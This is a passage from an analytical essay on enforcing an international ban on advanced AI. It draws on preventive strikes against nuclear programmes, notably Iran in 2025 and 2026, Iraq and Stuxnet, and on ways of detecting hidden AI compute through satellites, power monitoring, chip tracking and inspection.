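In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for patterns in such decisions across the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. The attacks include wartime raids, such as those on a German-controlled plant in occupied Norway. The study excludes the Soviet plans of 1969 because China already had the bomb.

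A country was more likely to attack another country's programme, or consider doing so, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the other country's government was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policy interests conflicted. In the statistical model, the coefficient for past conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict clearly raised the likelihood, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reproduced the coefficient in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

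Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2009 version of the paper reports that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. Yet Fuhrmann writes that the expected military consequences helped to stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials held back partly because they feared condemnation.

The two findings are compatible, because the study groups attacks with plans that governments abandoned. A powerful enemy frightens leaders into considering a strike, but is also dangerous enough to make them drop the idea. The danger of retaliation may therefore do little to stop leaders from considering a strike, but much to stop them from carrying it out. Fuhrmann and Kreps could hardly measure this second effect in peacetime, because Osirak was the only peacetime attack in the period they covered.

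A companion study by the same two scholars examines whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 worked. Peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids did worse, often because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where to aim. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that a raid can also help indirectly by frightening off foreign suppliers, as when France stopped aiding Iraq's programme after Osirak. The successful attacks came early, when the danger was still distant and the legal case for using force was weakest.

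In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that when leaders prefer preventive force is explained by the beliefs they already hold about the spread of nuclear weapons and about the particular adversary. She compares five American presidents and several Israeli prime ministers, according to Georgia Tech. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson make a good comparison because they faced the same Chinese programme with many of the same advisers. Kennedy was pessimistic about a nuclear-armed China, while Johnson thought the United States could live with one.

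Even that comparison is imperfect. By September 1964 President Johnson had Robert Johnson's studies and Khrushchev's refusal, and he faced an election. Kennedy might also have held back under those conditions. But if Whitlark is right, a country planning to build prohibited AI cannot rely on what it knows of today's leaders, because an election could replace a president who would tolerate the project with one who would not.

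The way cases are selected limits all this research. A government that gave up the idea of a bomb because it expected an attack would have left no programme to study, so threats may have prevented more than the record shows. Scholars also learn about abandoned attack plans mainly from countries that open their archives, which probably makes the United States look unusually interested in preventive war. In the study of delay, the attackers presumably favoured targets they expected to destroy, so the modest delays at Osirak and al-Kibar suggest little about what bombing would have achieved against China's scattered plants. The leaders Whitlark studied all governed countries with powerful air forces, and a leader without one may never consider a strike, whatever he believes.

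### Why they held back

Expected retaliation mattered most in Korea. Perry thought the danger was high and that he could destroy the target, but he still preferred to try sanctions. In the Chinese case, the Joint Chiefs had described the risk of retaliation by April 1963, but Kennedy kept looking for a way to act for months. The idea lost top-level support under Johnson, who saw less danger in a Chinese bomb. In the punisher's rule, V, the expected harm, had fallen, while what the United States stood to lose by attacking had stayed much the same.

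Lyndon Johnson could also expect to deter China after it had the bomb. If a ban's supporters are right about superintelligence, governments could not rely on deterrence once it was built, because nobody could reliably control the system or threaten it with retaliation. A government that believed this would have less reason to wait than Johnson did. But early evidence about a new AI system might leave plenty of room for doubt, and a government that had doubts could wait as he did.

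A treaty might make it easier to find a partner, since its members would already have agreed that the forbidden project was dangerous. The 1963 test ban is a discouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it that August and China denounced it, yet a year later Dobrynin still would not discuss joint action. The two superpowers had agreed to limit their own tests, but not to enforce the limits against anyone else.

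China and North Korea both got the bomb, but this should not greatly reassure a would-be defector, because rivals may have come close to attacking them. By December 1963, ten months before China's first nuclear test, the US Joint Chiefs had finished a plan for a large conventional air attack on China's nuclear facilities. Horschig's data for *Turning a Blind Eye* also show that preventive attacks became more common between 1942 and 2023.

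## Iran, attacked in 2025 and again in 2026

Iran faced public threats of attack for more than twenty years before anyone carried them out on a large scale. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Israeli leaders then warned repeatedly that they would not let Iran get a nuclear weapon, and successive American presidents said that all options were on the table. Iran is a better test than Iraq or Syria of whether an open threat can deter a country, because Iraq received only vague warnings before Israel bombed its reactor, and Syria received none.

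### Two red lines

Israel and the United States wanted to stop Iran at different points. In March 2012 President Barack Obama told an interviewer that he would prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and that he did not bluff. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, wanted to stop it earlier, while it was still collecting the uranium for one. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. At the United Nations that September, Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb, at the point where Iran would have enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to finish a weapon quickly.

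For a while Iran stayed behind both lines. Its engineers turned part of the 20 per cent uranium into reactor fuel, which kept the remaining stock just below what one bomb would need. But they also installed thousands more centrifuges, so Iran could cross Netanyahu's line faster if it chose to. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep a stock of no more than 300 kilograms.

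President Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that level by June 2025. The agency estimates that about 42 kilograms, enriched further, would be enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for ten.

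Iran had thus gone far past Israel's line without crossing Obama's. Governments enforcing an AI ban could also draw different lines. If one objected only to fully automated research and another to any large undeclared cluster of chips, a developer could satisfy the first and still provoke the second.

### What the threats achieved before 2025

Iranian leaders had reasons to keep advancing their nuclear programme. Each step was small, and they could offer to reverse it in exchange for relief from sanctions. Israel had also threatened for years without attacking. Netanyahu and his defence minister considered a strike between 2010 and 2012, but Obama and Israel's military and intelligence chiefs objected. Iran meanwhile put its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain, out of reach of Israeli bombs. In the punisher's rule, Fordow's location lowered d, the share of the harm that an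 Israeli strike could avert.

Yet Iran did not build a bomb. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. The United States had invaded Iraq that spring, which gave Iranian leaders good reason to fear they might be next. But the invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons against Iran and was one of its main reasons for wanting a bomb. Fear of an invasion and the loss of this motive therefore explain the halt equally well.

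In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was still not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Khamenei had also declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam. He may have held back because he feared an attack, or because he wanted only the ability to build a bomb, which gave him bargaining power without the penalties that a test would bring.

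The threats probably shaped Iran's nuclear programme more than they slowed it. They gave Iran a reason to build underground and may have helped keep it from trying to make a bomb, though for several years it had enough enriched uranium to try. They did not stop it from accumulating that uranium. The 2015 agreement slowed the programme much more. While it held, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the time at about twelve days. Sabotage, including the Stuxnet worm, had caused only limited delays.

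### Why Israel attacked in June 2025

For years the most obvious reason not to bomb Iran was that its allies would retaliate, above all Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia with well over 100,000 rockets aimed at Israel. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and destroyed much of its arsenal. A month later Israeli aircraft hit Iran's best air defences, and in December rebels overthrew the Syrian government, another Iranian ally. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel twice that year and done little damage. Within a few months, an attacker could expect fewer losses and a lower risk of a ruinous war, while Iran's growing stock of uranium made waiting look worse.

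Diplomacy was failing as well. The United States had held indirect talks with Iran since April 2025, and the two sides had scheduled a sixth round for 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service. American negotiators wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran refused. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day.

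IAEA inspectors planned to visit the new plant on 13 June but never reached it because Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel attacked nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders. It called the campaign "pre-emptive", saying Iran was "closer than ever" to a weapon, according to a parliamentary briefing reproduced in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). "Preventive" is the better word given Gabbard's testimony in March, because nobody has shown that Iran was about to use a weapon or had decided to build one.

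Israel could not destroy Fordow by itself. On 22 June the United States attacked it, along with Natanz and Isfahan, using bombs that no other country had. David Lammy, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain had taken no part in either country's attacks, and quoted the American defence secretary, who had called the American strikes "intentionally limited" (Hansard, 2025). Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

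### How much time the 2025 strikes bought

Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Within two weeks, officials had given estimates of how long the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program, ranging from months to many years.

| Source of estimate | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | 24 June | A few months' delay |
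| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Many years' delay |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| IAEA head Rafael Grossi | 29 June | Some enrichment possible within months |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | 2 July | One to two years' delay, probably nearer two |

The officials were partly answering different questions. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding large plants, which Iran might not need. If Iran could recover its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, it could finish enriching it in a small hidden plant, because most of the work was already done. The Israeli commission acknowledged this when it added that the delay could last indefinitely if Iran had no access to its nuclear material.

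Inspectors have not been able to check how much of that uranium survived. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The uranium resembles the saved copies of AI models that Abecassis thinks would let developers restart after sabotage. In both cases, an attacker can destroy the expensive machinery and still leave the defector with most of what it produced. Copies of an AI model would also be far easier to hide than several hundred kilograms of uranium.

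The strikes also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear program. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) notes that Iran passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA 2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. By March 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months, and Grossi could not assure governments that none had been diverted to a weapon (IAEA 2026).

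This made a second attack more likely, because a government that cannot see what survived the first may assume the worst, which raises V, the harm it expects. Iran also had a reason to keep inspectors away from whatever had survived, since their reports could help its enemies choose targets.

### A believed threat that did not make Iran give way

In January and February 2026 the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Fearon would call this sinking costs. The United States had bombed Iran eight months earlier, so Iranian leaders must have known it might do so again. Grossi attended indirect talks between the two governments in Geneva on 17 February, but the talks produced no agreement.

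Iran may have expected another short war that it could survive, as it had in 2025. It may also have doubted that it would be safe if it complied, an assurance that compellence requires, because Israel had attacked in June 2025, two days before the next scheduled talks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later complained that "it was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table". He has an interest in blaming Washington, but both attacks interrupted negotiations.

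The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. Trump said that day that he wanted to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and to destroy its missiles and missile industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Some members of Congress asked why another war was necessary if the first, in 2025, had obliterated the enrichment plants.

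Trump also wanted to destroy Iran's navy and stop its allies from destabilising the region, and he encouraged Iranians to take over their government. The draft AI treaties would forbid an attacker from pursuing that last aim. These other aims make the war weaker evidence about enforcement. Two governments fought Iran partly because of its nuclear programme, but the war doesn't show that they would have fought on this scale over the programme alone.

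### Iran's retaliation and the bill

Iran retaliated far more widely after the 2026 attack than after the 2025 one. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Iran had fired over 900 missiles and over 3,000 drones across 13 countries by 17 March (Hansard (2026)), an average of more than 200 a day. Defenders intercepted most of them, but others damaged ports, airports and gas facilities. Iranian strikes also hit data centres in the Gulf. In May a drone strike damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station then needed backup diesel generators (IAEA (2026)).

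Iran's most effective weapon was its position on the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil passes. Iranian attacks and threats largely stopped the traffic. Without nuclear weapons, Iran had raised fuel prices for people far from the war. Under the punisher's rule, that harm would count toward the cost of a strike even if no larger war followed.

The war cost the United States far more than bombing Osirak had cost Israel. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that American operations had cost $38 billion by 1 August, and a Pentagon report of "strategic inventory shortfalls" of munitions. By November the Defense Department put the cost at $48.3 billion. Researchers counted 42 American aircraft lost or damaged in the first 40 days, according to Dawn's *Congressional report details losses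 of 42 US aircraft in Iran campaign* (2026). The war killed thousands of people, and many commentators blamed it in part for the Republican Party's heavy defeat in the November elections.

A future American president may remember those elections when deciding whether to enforce an AI ban. Voters can punish a president for carrying out a threat as well as for abandoning one, and after 2026 a country considering breaking the ban could reasonably count more on voters opposing enforcement.

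### Who shared the burden

Israel and the United States began the war alone. Britain stayed out of the first strikes, and its prime minister told Parliament that this was deliberate because he preferred a negotiated settlement (Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*). In the early days, British, French and several Arab forces took part only in defence. The UN secretary-general and many governments condemned the American and Israeli attack, while the Security Council condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states.

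The British prime minister said on 1 March that Iran was attacking countries that had not attacked it (Starmer (2026), in *PM statement on Iran*). Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran because Iranian weapons were landing on their territory. Their part in the war is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have volunteered to enforce a nuclear ban.

America's European allies were more willing to vote against Iran than to fight it. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Britain, France and Germany backed the United States. Russia, China and Niger voted against and eight states abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association expects the Council to do nothing, because Russia and China can veto any action. A similar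 report in 2006 led the Council to impose sanctions.

Free-riding explains part of this pattern. Many governments did not want Iran to have a nuclear bomb but left the attacks to two countries. Some of them, however, thought bombing was the wrong method, and a government that stays out for that reason would not join an attack even if it expected others to share the burden. A rule for dividing the burden of enforcing an AI ban would therefore solve free-riding but not disagreement about the method.

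### Where things stood in December 2026

The fighting has not led to a settlement. A ceasefire began on 8 April. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement, and Vice-President JD Vance said Iran would readmit inspectors, as Xinhua reported in *Vance says Strait of Hormuz open, Iran to allow IAEA inspectors back* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on shipping. The 60 days ran out in August without an agreement, and by September the two countries were again exchanging limited strikes.

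In November Trump called the war "effectively over" militarily. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said economic pressure had made major combat unnecessary for now. In early December talks remained stalled, the American navy was still blockading Iran's ports, and British maritime authorities had reported six incidents involving tankers in three days, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

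Iran's nuclear programme is smaller than it was before June 2025, but outsiders know less about it. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, and air strikes in 2026 hit nuclear facilities again. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, whether it is working or whether it contains any uranium. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that US intelligence has gaps.

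Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued in the spring that Iran's nuclear programme was "exactly what it was before this war" (*Iran war has cost the US $25 billion, Pentagon says* (2026)). Smith opposed the war, and nobody can check his claim until inspectors return. Iran's enriched uranium, which was Israel's main worry in 2025, may still be in the country after two wars. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in November that Iran would not send it abroad as part of any peace deal.

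### Whether others will finish quickly, hide or arm first

A government watching these events could conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop just short of building a bomb. North Korea built one, and nobody has bombed it since its first nuclear test. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader.

The defector's calculation has so far assumed that nobody attacks a country that stays out of the race. Let π₀ be the chance that someone attacks it anyway, doing the same damage k. Staying out is then worth −π₀k instead of zero. Suppose, as before, that the forbidden project is worth 100, that a strike is certain if the country races and would remove 90 per cent of that gain, and that k is 20. Racing is worth 10 − 20, or −10. A country that expects peace if it stays out will stay out, but one that thinks an attack is more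 than 50 per cent likely anyway does better to race. A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, so attacks on countries that have not crossed the line weaken the threat.

Israeli and American officials would answer that Iran had not complied. It had enriched uranium far beyond what its power station needed, and the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations. On that view, a country should stop earlier and let inspectors confirm that it has. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, opened its sites to inspectors and suffered no attack afterwards. But it was also changing its government and making peace with its neighbours, so its enemies had fewer other reasons to attack it.

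Iran has not openly concluded from the attacks that it should arm. It still denies developing nuclear weapons, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). In November 2026 its foreign ministry said that Iran would keep its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for as long as it remained a member. Iran also told the IAEA that it would resume full inspections when conditions allowed, but that it could not discuss them while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). A government secretly building a bomb would make the same promises, so they are weak evidence that Iran is not building one. Its refusal to open the bombed sites is stronger evidence, and suggests that it has at least chosen to hide what it has left.

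Finishing a bomb before rivals notice is also hard. Israel found and killed senior Iranian scientists in the first hours of the 2025 campaign, which suggests that its spies might have noticed an order to build a bomb. If they had discovered the effort partway through, it would have brought on the attack that the bomb was supposed to prevent. An AI developer might face less of this risk if it could turn permitted research into prohibited research without building anything new.

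There is much less evidence about other countries, and this may remain true for years. Iraq's expansion of its nuclear programme after the attack on Osirak stayed largely hidden until the 1991 war. Governments can also seek protection without building a bomb. In September 2025, after Israel had bombed both Iran and a target in Qatar, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. The agreement did not prevent Iranian missile attacks on Saudi Arabia in 2026, and Pakistan helped to mediate between Tehran and Washington. A government considering defection may have learned more from the Strait of Hormuz, which gave Iran a way to retaliate that it did not have to build.

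## Proving who broke the ban and who struck back

Attribution means establishing who did something, and enforcing an AI ban could require it twice. The punishers have to show that a country broke the ban. If they respond with covert sabotage, that country has to work out who attacked it. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it did not have. A few years later the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and no government has admitted sending it.

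### Weapons that Iraq no longer had

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence branch disagreed about the nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for centrifuges. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that he was relying on "solid sources" and described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The laboratory claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let the Americans question. Curveball later admitted making it up.

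UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew slightly further than Iraq's limit of 150 kilometres. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said Iraq had still not accounted for large stocks it once held. He said he needed months to finish, but the invasion began thirteen days later.

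Iraq had behaved as though it were guilty. It used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and it hid a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. In 1991 it secretly destroyed much of its stockpile and kept few records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response if he kept inspectors out.

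The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to start again once sanctions ended.

An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a country trains a prohibited model, gets scared, and deletes both the model and its records. If an informant later reports the project, the country cannot prove that no copy survives.

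The mistake made later accusations harder to act on, even sound ones. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, but the House of Commons rejected the government's motion on military action by 285 votes to 272. David Cameron, the prime minister, conceded during the debate that nobody could be 100 per cent certain and that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. Weariness with war and doubts about what a strike would achieve also cost him votes. The effect was not permanent. In 2018 Britain joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites, without asking Parliament first.

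### A worm without an owner

A Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. The worm had been changing the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while the control room's instruments showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

Estimates of the delay vary more than estimates of the damage. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the worm had set Iran back a year and a half to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found the evidence of serious damage inconclusive and noted that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attack. The shorter estimates are easier to believe, because the officials had reason to exaggerate and Iran replaced the broken machines quickly.

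Outside researchers identified the target of the Stuxnet worm before anyone could name the attacker. Most of the infected computers were in Iran, and the worm did its damage only where it found equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. It also exploited several previously unreported software flaws, which suggested that a well-funded state had built it. These clues, together with motive, pointed to the United States and Israel. Stronger evidence came in June 2012, when Sanger reported in *The New York Times*, after interviewing officials from several countries, that the two governments had built the worm together.

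Neither government confirmed it. An admission would have given Iran a justification for retaliating and helped other countries justify similar attacks on American power stations and factories. It might also have exposed methods that the attackers wanted to use again. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on American banks and for one in 2012 that disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. These attacks may have been retaliation for Stuxnet, though Iran was also angry about sanctions. If they were, deniability did not prevent retaliation, but no country went to war over Stuxnet.

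### Whether anonymous sabotage can deter

A punisher that hides its part in an attack gives the victim less reason to escalate, which lowers e, the chance of a major war, but it also makes the attack less useful as a warning. According to Sanger's sources, the attackers wanted the failures at Natanz to look like the result of bad parts or incompetence. While the deception worked, Stuxnet could delay Iran but not deter it, because Iranian leaders did not know that anyone was punishing them. They kept installing centrifuges even after Stuxnet was discovered and they learned of the attack.

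One reply is that a defector can fear sabotage without knowing who will commit it. A wrecked training run sets its owner back just as far if the saboteur stays anonymous. The defector's calculation depends on π, the chance that somebody strikes, and on the damage done, but not on who strikes. A government that expects one of five rivals to ruin its project can be deterred even if it never learns which. It might even mistake ordinary faults for sabotage and spend months looking for an intruder.

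This is true, but the government must also be able to tell which activities provoke sabotage. If unexplained failures affect permitted and forbidden projects alike, a country gains nothing by complying. The punishing states could announce the rule publicly but keep quiet about each attack. Israel did something similar when it declared the Begin Doctrine openly and then said nothing for years about bombing the Syrian reactor.

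Anonymous attacks also weaken the defector's own threats. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment, because a victim that cannot identify its attacker does not know whom to punish. The United States could promise massive retaliation for sabotage of its data centres, as some of MAIM's critics have suggested, and still not know who was responsible. It might also retaliate against the wrong country, so a third state could sabotage the data centres to provoke a quarrel between the United States and China.

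### What outsiders can see

The largest AI sites are easy to detect. In July 2026 the biggest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, drew 1,246 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that outsiders find these sites largely by their cooling equipment and can estimate their capacity closely from satellite images and building permits.

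*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how detection fails as sites shrink and look more and more like ordinary buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

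Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. In the one open study that supports this figure, a recognition program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program, but they may also face a government that is trying to hide its sites.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as twenty American homes. Utilities already find loads like this. Canada's BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers were paying for, located thousands of illegal cannabis farms, and cut theft by more than 80 per cent. An operator could hide the chips behind a factory's meter, but in many of Parshall's scenarios inspectors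 could still expect to find part of a hidden network if they made about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace safety inspectors make.

These methods suit a government looking for lawbreakers on its own territory. But a state running a secret project controls the power company and can withhold or falsify its records. It can also generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

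Chip sales are another source of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect further work to identify the owners of all but about a million of the rest. Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

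Staff could also expose a banned project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a network of small hidden sites would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of locations, and that some of those technicians would reveal the operation. A state could run one large hidden site with far fewer people, and could threaten their families to keep them quiet.

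### What they cannot see

None of this reveals what the chips are computing. The country in the opening scene could use the same machines for weather forecasts and a prohibited training run. Military AI may leave no outward sign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates Chinese computing power from known uses, says that military use "leaves essentially no public trace".

Jason Ross Arnold objects to MAIM on this ground in AI Frontiers. He argues that rivals watch chips and data centres because these are what they can observe, although better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report it in time, and in the United States it is spread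 over at least a dozen laboratories. More aggressive spying could make matters worse, because a government cannot easily tell whether a foreign agent is monitoring its work or stealing it.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a prohibited AI project, and respond with sabotage. Or it might overlook a new kind of model and learn of it only after China had become unbeatable.

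DeepSeek's R1 is stronger evidence for his argument than he says. The company reported training R1's base model with 2,048 chips. At Parshall's rate of about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, they would draw just over 3 MW, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Yet Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took four to five times the computation that the draft treaties would allow, so a country could break the ban in a building that looks like a hospital.

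An AI ban avoids some of Arnold's problem by forbidding large training runs, whatever they produce. Inspectors then need to measure computation, which is easier than judging intelligence. But the limit on training runs has to keep falling as algorithms improve, towards runs too small for anyone to detect.

### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, near the lower end of that range, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years, a thousand times the draft treaties' limit. They would draw about 32 MW, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide such a load. On the same assumptions, twenty chips could reach the treaties' limit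 of 10²⁴ in two years. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of finding a run a thousand times over the limit, but would probably miss one that barely exceeds it.

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has made a larger estimate for its Plan A, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly under joint inspection. According to a comment quoting the estimate on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The group put 80 per cent probability on that range. Before allowing for the chance of detection, the median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Colossus 2 contains. According to the post, team members had different intuitions and substantial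 uncertainty remains.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's view that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, inspectors would have years to find it. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a much faster threat, in which a country six months behind a paused leader secretly resumes research at full speed. The country would need twelve months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed two years later, because its computing power would have kept growing while the leader's AI stood still.

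The two results differ mainly because Gan's country uses all its research capacity, while the AI Futures Project's cheat has only the chips it managed to hide. A national effort on Gan's scale would be hard to hide unless the country could secretly redirect data centres that inspectors thought they understood. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but they reveal a timing problem. Parshall hopes to find a hidden network within two years, since a longer run would not be worth starting, but that would be far too slow against a determined country that was only months behind.

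### Looking inside

Inspectors with access to a data centre can learn much more. They can post cameras, measure the power and network traffic of each group of machines, and repeat part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. Parshall cites research showing that training and ordinary use draw power in different patterns, which a meter can detect. If doubts remain, inspectors can demand that the machines stay off. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about known sites and much less confident about others. The eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones.

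Much of the equipment is not finished. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the system Plan A needs is one to two years away. Governments could start sooner by using human inspectors and requiring that unexplained machines be switched off, but companies would lose a lot of useful computing.

Inspection also exposes secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the inspectors might have been spies. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is even harder to inspect,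 because military and civilian systems are often identical and a thorough inspection would reveal both. An innocent country may therefore refuse a visit and look guilty, as Iraq did.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 suspicious sites, and that 50 of them, or 5 per cent, really are violations. The agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the innocent sites. They flag 45 guilty sites and 95 innocent ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged site is guilty:

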